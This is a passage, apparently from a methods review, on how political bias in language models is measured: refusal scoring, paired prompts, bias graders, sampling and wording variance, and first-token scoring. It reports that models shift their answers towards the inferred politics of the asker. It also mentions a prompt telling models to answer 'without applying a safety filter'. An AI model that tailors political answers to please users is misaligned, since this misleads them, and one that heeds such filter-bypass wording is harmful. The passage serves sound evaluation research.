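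The avoidance rates support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A model can avoid nine statements in ten and still show a strong political lean on the tenth, and the left-right estimate for ChatGPT rests on about 7% of its responses. The labels also had no neutral option, so a response that fairly described both sides was probably labeled "prefer not to answer", as refusals were. Because the scale was calibrated on the team's own liberal and conservative models, a balanced score means a position between those two. This was a pilot study of two models that are now old, but its two-stage method is still useful because it scores avoidance and lean separately and accounts for which statements each model avoided.

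### Taking a position, refusing and asserting a default

A larger and more recent audit makes refusal a main result. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In the abortion conversations, the user asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two LLM judges put each reply into one of three categories:

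- The system takes a position when it gives a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" counts, because the system endorses a balanced view.
- It refuses when it declines to give a view, changes the subject or describes the different sides without endorsing any of them.
- It asserts a default when it states one side as simply correct, without presenting it as an opinion.

Timoneda scored positions and asserted defaults from 0 to 10 and analysed refusals separately. Asserted defaults were rare on abortion but common on climate change, where the usual reply stated the scientific consensus as fact. The judges agreed on 93.9% of the answers, but their labels matched a human coder's less closely, with a correlation of 0.74 on a sample of 700.

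As a control, other users asked about pineapple on pizza.

| System | Refused on abortion | Refused on pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 27% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 58% |

Claude and Grok readily give opinions on low-stakes questions, so their avoidance of abortion questions is specific to the topic. Mistral's avoidance is harder to interpret because it also avoided more than half of the pizza questions.

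When response rates differ this much, a model's apparent stance can depend on how refusals are scored. When Grok took a position on abortion, its average ranged from 0.07 to 4.05 depending on the user's politics, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. When refusals were scored as 5, the midpoint, its average stayed close to 5 for every group of users. Dropping refusals makes Claude's average a poor guide to what it would tell users who aren't strongly conservative. It took a position in 48 of 139 replies to strongly conservative users but refused 97% of the time with everyone else, so nearly three quarters of its scored answers went to that one group.

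Timoneda also tested how much the missing answers could matter by giving every refusal whichever extreme score would most weaken a finding. Under this test, GPT-5.5's abortion answers still shifted towards the user's own view. For Claude, whose estimate came from only 65 answers, the shift could have gone in either direction.

How a scheme defines refusal affects a model's score as much as the arithmetic does. If a model explains the case for and against rent control without recommending either, the IssueBench scheme labels the answer "neutral/ambivalent" and adds a zero to the mean, while Timoneda's counts it as a refusal and leaves it out. This affects how to read headlines such as *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues. GPT stood out in that study for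 writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. Those texts score zero, so they pull a model towards the middle of the scale even if it never argues for a centrist policy.

### Lean in an answer that looks balanced

An answer that takes no position can still lean towards one. In Timoneda's audit, Gemma refused to take a side in all 900 of its answers about abortion. But in the small talk before the question, its replies to strongly liberal users leaned towards legal abortion. They averaged 6.04, 6.54 and 7.03 on the first three statements, where 5 means no lean.

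For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the midterms. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, so counting endorsements would have revealed almost nothing. Two LLM judges instead rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They found differences between answers, but these averaged only about a tenth of a point. In the project's preliminary analysis, the differences seem to come from what the answers emphasize, since the sources and the tone hardly varied.

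In 2024 Yejin Bang and colleagues proposed scoring the content of a model's answer on a political issue separately from its style, meaning how positive or negative the wording is. An answer could give each side of the rent-control debate two arguments and still call one side's supporters "families" and the other's "speculators". A measure of style would detect that slant, but a count of arguments would miss it. An answer can also have an even tone but a one-sided choice of facts. The prominence of each argument matters more as answers get longer.

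On an anchored scale, the judge places the answer between two texts on the topic, one left-wing and one right-wing, which the researcher writes or finds. Chalkidis's pairs of topic-specific poles are one version. Anchors make the score easier to interpret, because 0.3 to the left is then a position between two texts that anyone can read. They also determine where the middle is. Suppose the left-wing text calls for a freeze on all rents and the right-wing text for an end to every rent rule. An answer that favours a modest annual cap would land near the centre. If the researcher replaced the freeze with a milder left-wing text that also asks for a modest cap, the same answer would land at the left end. If the anchors are very extreme, almost every ordinary answer falls near the middle, and real differences between models look small.

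Another option is to ask readers whether the answers seem slanted, as Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did in their study of perceived left-leaning slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they also found that a small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Researchers do not have to write the anchors or decide in advance which words are loaded, and the method captures anything readers notice, including tone and order. But readers can miss a slant, or see one where the model has only reported a fact they dislike. Perceived slant is therefore good evidence of whether people will trust a model, but weaker evidence of whether its answers are fair.

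### Paired prompts

Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares answers with each other, so its test doesn't need a midpoint. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair sets the same kind of task from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for a Democratic healthcare policy and another for a Republican one. The nine types of task also include stories, jokes, analysis and direct questions about the model's opinion.

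A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether a pair of answers is even-handed, whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether the model being tested refuses. A pair is even-handed if both answers engage with the request and have similar depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. A refusal of one side's request shows up in both the even-handedness and refusal measures, which solves the problem that Kashif and colleagues found with single responses.

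On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. The set-ups differed, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Llama also had the highest refusal rate, 9%, but refusals cannot explain all of its uneven pairs. They could have affected at most 18% of the pairs, even if each refusal fell in a different pair, and 34% were uneven.

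A pair counts as uneven whether the better answer went to the left or to the right, so Llama's 66% does not show which side it favoured. A pair test can also miss a lean that appears only when the user doesn't ask for a side. For example, a model could write equally good essays for and against rent control and still favour rent control when a user asks how it works.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, covering 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Raw agreement overstates the graders' reliability when most pairs pass. If each grader passed 90% of the pairs, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.56. According to Anthropic, the graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

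Newer Claude models score close to the top of the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. In an earlier card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the prompts and raised opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, puts the score of the later 5.5 models at 99% in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). At 98.3%, only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs fail, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Anthropic also updates the evaluation occasionally,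 so an older model's score can change from one card to the next.

Anthropic's refusal rates of 2% to 5% are far below the 92% that Timoneda found for Claude on abortion, but the two tests define refusal differently. Anthropic mostly asks for help with a task and counts a refusal when the model declines to help, while Timoneda asks for the model's own view and counts a refusal when the model withholds it. A balanced explanation of the abortion debate can therefore count as a refusal in Timoneda's test but not in Anthropic's.

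### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI's evaluation scores individual answers to questions that range from neutral to politically charged. On border policy, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer for five kinds of bias: personal political expression, asymmetric coverage, political refusals, dismissing the user's viewpoint (for example, by putting their words in scare quotes), and escalation, which means echoing and amplifying the user's slant.

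An unjustified refusal therefore raises the bias score, but the same refusal would make the model look less biased in a study that counts refusals as neutral.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal wording had a larger effect than charged conservative wording. The models rarely refused to answer.

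OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because the denominator includes all responses, even recipes and code. If one response in 100 were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

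### Is equal treatment neutral?

Both companies treat balance between the two sides as the goal. Timoneda objects that neutrality "is still an explicit position on how to handle political speech". One reason to agree is that someone has to decide which questions have two legitimate sides. Few people would want a chatbot to give the case for Nazism the same care as the case against it, and a balanced answer on climate change would misstate the evidence. Someone also has to decide what the two sides are. Anthropic's prompt pairs focus on American politics, which has two large parties, and a Swedish or Swiss voter might not recognize either side. Even within one country, a pair leaves out anyone who rejects both positions.

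OpenAI counts uneven coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and it says that a model's factual grounding should stay the same however slanted the question is. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and it lists factual accuracy as a separate requirement. It favours even-handedness because a model that argues better for one side, or won't engage with the other, makes it harder for people to form their own judgement. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", that other measures might give quite different results, and that its test gives every topic equal weight regardless of how much voters care about it. It published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could change them.

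These replies deal with the charge that equal treatment means treating every claim as equally true. They leave open who decides which questions are contested, and a developer that decides this privately can improve its score by moving a difficult topic to the settled list. Timoneda's audit shows one way to make the decision public, which is to register a target for each political topic before collecting any data. The targets were between 4 and 6 for abortion and Catalan independence, and 10 for climate change and for condemning Nazism. Readers can then dispute the targets and the scoring rules. For instance, the registered rules score the answer that Spain should resolve the Catalan question within its constitutional framework as leaning unionist, though it may sound neutral.

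## How much does a score move when the question is repeated, reworded or put by someone else?

A chatbot can answer the same political question differently from one run to the next, so any score needs a margin of error. Repeating the question shrinks only part of that margin. The rest comes from the choice of questions, their wording and what the prompt reveals about the person asking.

### Repeating the question

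Suppose a model must answer "agree" or "disagree" to the proposition that cities should adopt rent control, and it agrees in 70% of draws. If agreement scores +1 and disagreement −1, its true mean is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both scores have a square of 1, so the variance of a single answer is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured mean and the true one, depends on the number of draws N:

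SE = √(0.84 / N)

If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and the opposite answer 30% of the time, and the answers are scored +1 and −1, the standard error of the mean score is about 0.41 with 5 draws and 0.09 with 100. A researcher who asks once will record the minority answer 30% of the time, and one who asks five times and takes the majority will still record it 16% of the time.

Leading models usually vary less than this on multiple-choice questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put 500 survey questions to six models four times at temperature 1.0, and in most cases a model chose the same option every time. Repeating a question a hundred times adds almost no information about a model this consistent.

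### More draws cannot replace more questions

Most tests contain several questions, and some put each question in several ways. If a test has Q questions, P wordings of each question and N draws of each wording, the variance of its average score is

Var(mean) = σ²(question) / Q + σ²(wording) / (Q × P) + σ²(sampling) / (Q × P × N)

The first variance measures how much the model's position differs between questions, the second between wordings of the same question, and the third between repeated answers to the same prompt.

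Suppose these variances are 0.36, 0.12 and 0.48. The table shows the standard error for several designs.

| Questions | Wordings of each | Draws of each | Answers collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

N appears only in the last term, so extra draws don't reduce the other two. Even a million draws of ten questions in one wording would leave a standard error of 0.22. The researcher would know precisely how the model answers those ten sentences but little about how it answers others.

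The question term matters only when the questions represent a wider set. A researcher can drop it when measuring only how a model answers the 62 propositions of the PCT, because all 62 are in the test, but needs it when using those answers to describe the model's politics.

The formula also holds only if wordings vary independently from question to question. Researchers often put one instruction in front of every question, and if that instruction pushes the answers to the left, it pushes all of them. The variance this adds to the score shrinks only as researchers try more instructions. If instructions typically shift the score by 0.1, a test with one instruction has a standard error of at least 0.1, even with a thousand questions.

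Experiments suggest that a question's wording often affects scores more than random sampling does. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also used a second online quiz, 8 Values, and varied the prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token. The prompt had a significant effect on all four scores for every model, and none of the decoding settings did.

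### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

Debevc and colleagues measured these effects on the PCT with eight open-weight models, four from Gemma 3 and four from Qwen 3. They varied the language (14 in all), the introductory text, the instruction, the order of question and options, the answer keys and the order of the options. They also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision. There were too many combinations to test them all, so they chose 300 that covered each feature evenly.

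They split the variance of each score into three parts:

Total variance ≈ response entropy + named factors + residual

Response entropy is the spread of a model's answers to a fixed prompt. The named factors are the features the researchers varied, and the residual is variation between prompts that no single feature explains. The economic score had more response entropy and less residual than the social score, and their totals were similar.

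Language was among the largest factors, often shifting a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to +10. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores about as much as French or German, so the shifts do not simply reflect how much text a model has seen in a language. The wording of the instruction and the order of the options also mattered, while numerical precision had the smallest effect. Nearly every factor was statistically significant in the larger models, but with 5,400 configurations per model even a trivial effect would be significant, so effect sizes are more informative.

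A shift of 0.8 points is small next to some of the leans. Gemma 3 12B averaged −2.73 on the economic axis, so a change of language that moved its score by 0.8 points would not bring it to the centre. Some introductions moved scores further. One told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the experiment where models wrote out an answer before choosing, it moved the social score between 0.59 and 3.12 points towards authoritarian.

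Debevc and colleagues also found that temperature zero can make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose a model agrees with a proposition with probability 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another. At temperature 1, individual answers vary a great deal, but the average scores are +0.02 and −0.02, so the wording hardly matters. At temperature zero, the model always agrees with the first wording and always disagrees with the second, so its answer stays the same when either prompt is repeated but reverses with a trivial change of wording. The effect was strongest in the Qwen models, and it is a reason for caution about studies that send each prompt once at temperature zero.

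### How careless answers score on the PCT

The PCT's makers keep its formula private, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it. They submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website, recorded the scores and fitted a formula that predicts new scores to within about 0.003 points. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score. The remaining proposition, about whether a free market needs curbs on monopolies, doesn't affect either score.

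Each economic proposition carries more weight than each social one because there are fewer of them. Switching the answer to one proposition from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. If a model answers at random, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points for the economic score and about 1.2 for the social score.

A model can also get a political score without responding to the content of the propositions. "Strongly disagree" is normally the first option, and a model that always picks the first option scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. The researchers therefore ran the test with the options and the answer keys in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels out a preference for the first option or the letter A.

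A drawback of the correction is that these habits now produce a score at the centre of the compass, as random guessing does. A score near zero could therefore come from a moderate model or from one whose answers have nothing to do with the questions. The individual answers help to distinguish the two. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored near the centre. It chose a "strongly" option for 79% of the economic propositions, but only half of its answers pointed left, the share expected by chance. With Gemma 3 27B, 71% pointed left. Telling the 27B model to answer as a centrist made its answers milder but not much more balanced. Its share of "strongly" options fell from 61% to 21%, while 64% of its answers still pointed left.

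Averaging over option orders does not correct a habit of always agreeing or always disagreeing, and it is unclear which way that habit pushes the score. Törnberg and Schimmel labelled the propositions by hand and counted agreement as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on 20. By their count, constant disagreement should push a model to the left, and the imbalance is greatest on the social axis. But in the reconstructed formula, constant strong disagreement pushes the social score towards authoritarian. These two results contradict each other, and anyone could check them by answering "strongly disagree" to all 62 propositions on the website.

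### Rewording and reversing a statement

A model that agrees with everything will agree that cities should adopt rent control and also that they should not. To catch this, researchers can reverse the statement and see whether the answer reverses too.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron and colleagues accepted a stance only if it passed a series of tests. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt and required the 95% confidence interval for the share of agreement to exclude both 0.45 and 0.55. A model that agreed 21 times out of 30 would fail this test, and one that agreed 22 times would pass. The stance also had to stay the same when the researchers paraphrased the statement or swapped the answer labels, and to reverse when they negated the statement or replaced it with its opposite.

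The largest model, Llama 2 70B, gave a clear majority answer to more than 80% of the statements, while Mistral 7B did so for about 40%. Llama's answers were also as consistent as people's when statements were paraphrased. On a sample of 50 statements, the kappa between its answers to the original and to a paraphrase was 0.89, compared with 0.90 for six students. But Llama gave the same answer to a statement and its negation much more often than the students did. A consistent respondent should have a strongly negative kappa between the two, and Llama's was −0.36, compared with −0.69 for the students.

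Ceron and colleagues then looked only at statements that passed every test. The larger models favoured environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but also the law-and-order policies associated with the right, and they had no consistent stance on migration. These models are now several generations old, and their pass rates are weak evidence about current ones. The filter also keeps the statements a model answers most consistently, so a political lean calculated from them may not hold for the statements that failed.

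Faulborn and colleagues kept all 89 statements and varied the prompts. They used three versions of each statement (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite) and combined them with ten openings, including one that presented the statement alone. Some openings asked for an opinion, one asked whether the statement was true, and another said "I would be really happy" to have the model's opinion. Three runs on 11 models gave 88,110 responses.

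The effect of rewording the prompt depended on the kind of model. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which was trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, leaned moderately left when the prompt said "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it said "Please respond to the provided statement". The versions trained to follow instructions stayed on the left, although the size of their lean changed. GPT-3.5 moved the most. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 shifted the scores further than other changes to the prompt's opening, and in no consistent direction.

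The choice of questionnaire also changed the ranking of the models. Faulborn and colleagues compared the rankings from the PCT and the World Values Survey using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.71 for economic issues and 0.60 for cultural ones. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.60 means that in roughly 11 pairs, the model that was further left on one questionnaire was further right on the other.

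A more recent study shows how sampling error can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes. They used direct questions, reversed questions, arguments for the other side, arguments for both sides and translations. The model's stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Translation had the strongest effect, and models tended to support the country whose language the prompt used.

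Some of the other 98 cases may be due to chance. The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt, ran each version once at temperature 0.9 and, for the direct questions, took the majority answer. If a model agrees 70% of the time whatever the wording, the majorities from two sets of three answers will still differ 34% of the time. With only one answer per wording, the researchers can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. Some of the prompts also contained an argument, and a model that changes its answer after reading one may be responding to the argument's content.

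### The same chatbot a month later

Everyday users do not control which version of a model answers them. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested how much this matters through the ordinary chat interfaces. Twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterm elections, he asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effect of the same 40 presidential actions on the United States, from −5 to +5. These scores are judgments of consequences, not answers to a political questionnaire, but they can drift in the same way.

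| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Extra difference between consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Further increase by day 25, without Mistral | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The last row leaves out the comparison between two settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed by only 0.38. The jump from one day to the next probably had little to do with the news, since Vasilyev also shuffled the list of actions each day. After that, the answers changed slowly, and switching chatbots usually made more difference than waiting a month.

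The larger changes came from the services. Midway through the month, Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 gave far more scores of zero than usual, up to 14% at one setting, and this stopped on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 changed on six days, and the only outward sign was that it gave a different date when asked for its knowledge cutoff.

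A test run on a single day cannot detect such a change, because the change affects every answer. Adding questions does not help, just as it does not remove the effect of an instruction shared by all the questions. Researchers can repeat the test on several days and record the dates so that others can check whether the service changed.

### Realistic requests

In a questionnaire, researchers ask for the model's opinion, but one of the most popular uses of chatbots is help with writing. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues extracted 3,916 templates and 212 political issues from five collections of real conversations. A template might be a request for an essay or blog post, with a gap for the issue. Each issue comes in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, which gives 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 possible prompts.

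The 636,000 prompts combine each version of an issue with 1,000 templates. The standard error of the share of answers with a given label is therefore at most about 1.6 percentage points, so chance explains little of a model's result on any one issue.

However, a large sample does not remove a slant that all the prompts share. Chalkidis compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written from scratch, using real prompts as examples. There were 2,700 of each kind, covering six topics and three types of request. Three LLM judges scored the answers from −2 to +2 between the two poles of each topic. These are the averages for GPT-5.4 mini when the prompt was supposed to be neutral on climate change, with negative numbers leaning towards urgent action:

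| Type of request | Templated prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |

The two methods' scores differed by 0.42 points on average across all the neutral prompts. Most of the gap came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. On immigration, the scores were nearly the same except in writing tasks.

Chalkidis attributes the gap to the phrase inserted into the templates. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that a response is needed. The one for Ukraine mentioned "the Russian invasion". Each topic had 50 templates per type of request, but they all contained the same loaded phrase, so averaging over them, or adding more, could not remove its effect.

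The synthetic prompts do not necessarily give the true lean, because another language model wrote them and the questions it wrote as neutral may be slanted. Human annotators did find them about as realistic as real prompts and clearly more realistic than the templated ones. When the prompts took a side, the two methods still differed by 0.41 points on average, in no consistent direction.

### From opinions to votes

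Changing the task can move a score more than changing the wording. In the Swiss study, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and correlated their position with how much each model agreed with them, once for the questionnaire and once for the referenda. A negative correlation means that the model agrees less with parties further to the right. The average correlation across eight models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referenda than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was six points lower.

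Two of the models voted no more out of habit than preference. Grok voted yes in three of the 48 referenda and Mistral in eight. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will look closer to the centre-right, whereas careless answers on the PCT can place a model at the centre.

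The other six models voted yes about half the time, so this cannot explain their results. Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become more cautious when a proposal has concrete costs. The models may also have read about the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referenda. Barmettler argues that remembering the outcomes would not determine which party a model agrees with, but a model that reproduced them would agree with each party as often as that party had been on the winning side. If centre parties win most often, memory alone would move the model towards the centre. Models matched the winning side about as often in referenda held after their release, which counts against this explanation, although there were few such votes.

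The language of the ballot also affected some models' answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages 97.9% of the time, but Mistral did so only half the time. Yes votes made up 17% of Mistral's answers in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and changed one sentence in front of them. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead. They gave these prompts to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the models' answers to 500 survey questions with American voters' answers. They measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move between options, and how far, to turn one set of answers into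 the other.

| Who the prompt says is asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70% to 77% |
| An academic who audits AI | Within 5 points of the figure above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The change also appeared on the PCT, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 when a conservative Republican was asking, and five of the six models crossed the midpoint. Random variation between answers cannot explain these shifts, because repeated answers in the conservative condition had a standard deviation of about a fifth of the average shift.

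However, a model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. The researchers have some evidence against this. Introducing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, does not sound like a request to play a role, but it still produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

Törnberg and Schimmel believe that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the option that Democrats favour 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. But a left-leaning model might name the answer it would normally give, which would also produce a figure near 75%.

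Their finding that the conservative cue had eight times the effect of the progressive one does not show that models adapt more readily to conservatives, because a model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can move only 25 points further towards them but 75 points away. It does show that a model's usual score is a poor guide to what it will tell a conservative. Less political identities made little difference. On the 30 most partisan questions, the distance from Democrats barely changed (−0.008) when the user was presented as a student doing civics homework and rose by 0.032 for a retiree, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican.

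### A noisy lean or several leans

These shifts could be noise around a real lean, in which case averaging over many questions and wordings would bring the estimate closer to the true value. The consistent direction of many results supports this view. Instruction-tuned models stayed on the left under all the openings that Faulborn and colleagues tried. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured which arguments models covered in written answers, which they put first and how far they developed them, rather than using a questionnaire. All eight models came out left-libertarian on all three measures, although the size of the lean varied.

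Comparisons between models also seem fairly robust. Barmettler cites a finding by Sakhawat and colleagues that differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance in scores, while differences in phrasing explained less than 2%. This supports ranking the models on a given test, but it is weaker evidence about any one model's lean, because the percentages depend on how much the sampled models differ.

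Alternatively, a model may have no single lean, only different leans in different situations. Noise should be unpredictable and shrink with averaging, but some of these shifts are predictable and don't average out. The conservative cue moved all six models in the same direction, and did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment. The Swiss questionnaire did not predict the direction of the referendum votes. Ceron and colleagues found left-wing stances on welfare alongside right-wing ones on crime, even after discarding every unstable answer. An average over such results reflects the mix of prompts as much as the model.

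The evidence supports a left-of-centre lean when an unidentified person puts general political questions to an instruction-tuned model, but it does not justify treating the size or even the direction of that lean as fixed. Suppose a model is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions when it knows nothing about the user, 30% when the user is a conservative and 90% when the user is a progressive. The same model would score 75% if no users reveal their politics, 67.5% if half do and they divide evenly between the two sides, and 52.5% if that half are all conservatives.

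## Does the first token's probability match the answer the model writes?

First-token scoring infers a model's answer from the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as its next token. It assumes that the model would begin its response with the letter of its answer, but chatbots often begin with something else.

### From probabilities to a choice

Suppose a prompt asks whether cities should adopt rent control and lists "A. Agree" and "B. Disagree". If x is the prompt and P(k | x) is the probability that the next token is the letter k, the score for option k is

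S(k) = P(k | x) / Σⱼ P(j | x)

where the sum runs over all the listed letters. This rescaling is known as renormalising. The researcher then takes the option with the largest score or keeps the whole distribution.

Suppose the model gives 0.04 to "A", 0.02 to "B", 0.50 to "I", 0.40 to "As" and 0.04 to other tokens. The score for "A" is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), so the study reports 67% agreement. But the model would start with one of those letters in only 6% of runs. In the rest, it would usually open with something like "I think" or "As an AI", and the score doesn't measure which side those answers would take.

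*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem misalignment. It also describes misinterpretation, where the first token is a valid letter but does not refer to that option. For example, an answer that begins "A possible answer could be C" counts as a vote for A. In the rent-control test, an answer that begins "A balanced view would be…" would count as agreement.

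Renormalised scores are still in use. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) divides the larger of the probabilities of "for" and "against" by their sum and treats the result as the model's certainty. GPT models scored near 1.0. But a model that gave 0.0099 to "for" and 0.0001 to "against" would also score 0.99, even though it would answer with one of those words only about once in 100 runs.

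### Six models and 414 opinion questions

Comparing the probabilities of the answer options suited earlier models better. GPT-3, released in 2020, followed instructions poorly, and researchers often couldn't interpret the text it wrote, so they used the probabilities instead. Later chatbots were trained to answer in conversation, so researchers could check the probabilities against the written replies.

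Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, made that check on six models, three from Llama 2 and three from Mistral. They asked 414 questions on public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, repeating each one ten times with the options in a different order. They tried four instructions. The loosest told the model to select one option. One stricter version told it to give only a single letter, and another told it to start with one. The fourth showed an example of the format, ending in "Answer: C".

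They trained a classifier to identify the choice in each written reply, using replies they had labelled by hand. It was 99% accurate on test data, compared with 55% for simple string matching, so classification errors explain little of what they found.

The two methods disagreed on 66.2% of answers for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates than the Llama models. Stricter instructions reduced these rates for five of the six models but did not eliminate the mismatch.

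Refusals caused part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused more than half of the questions under some instructions. The options included "Refused", but a model can also decline in prose, which the letter probabilities don't capture. A first-token study would therefore attribute political opinions to a chatbot even if its written answer is that it has none. Excluding the refusals still left a considerable mismatch.

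An example answer meant only to show the format can change the political result. With "Answer: C" in the prompt, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest first-token probability of any letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers replaced the example with "Answer: A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers moved towards A and B.

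A mismatch rate does not measure how far a model's average lean would move. If the errors favoured left and right equally, the average might barely change even at a rate of 66%. But errors can also be systematic, as with the pull towards C. If C were the conservative answer on most questions, the model would appear conservative.

Opinion questions have no answer key, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which method is better. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities. For the Mistral models, whose mismatch rates were between 9% and 15%, the two scores differed by less than one percentage point.

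### Preferences for a letter or a place in the list

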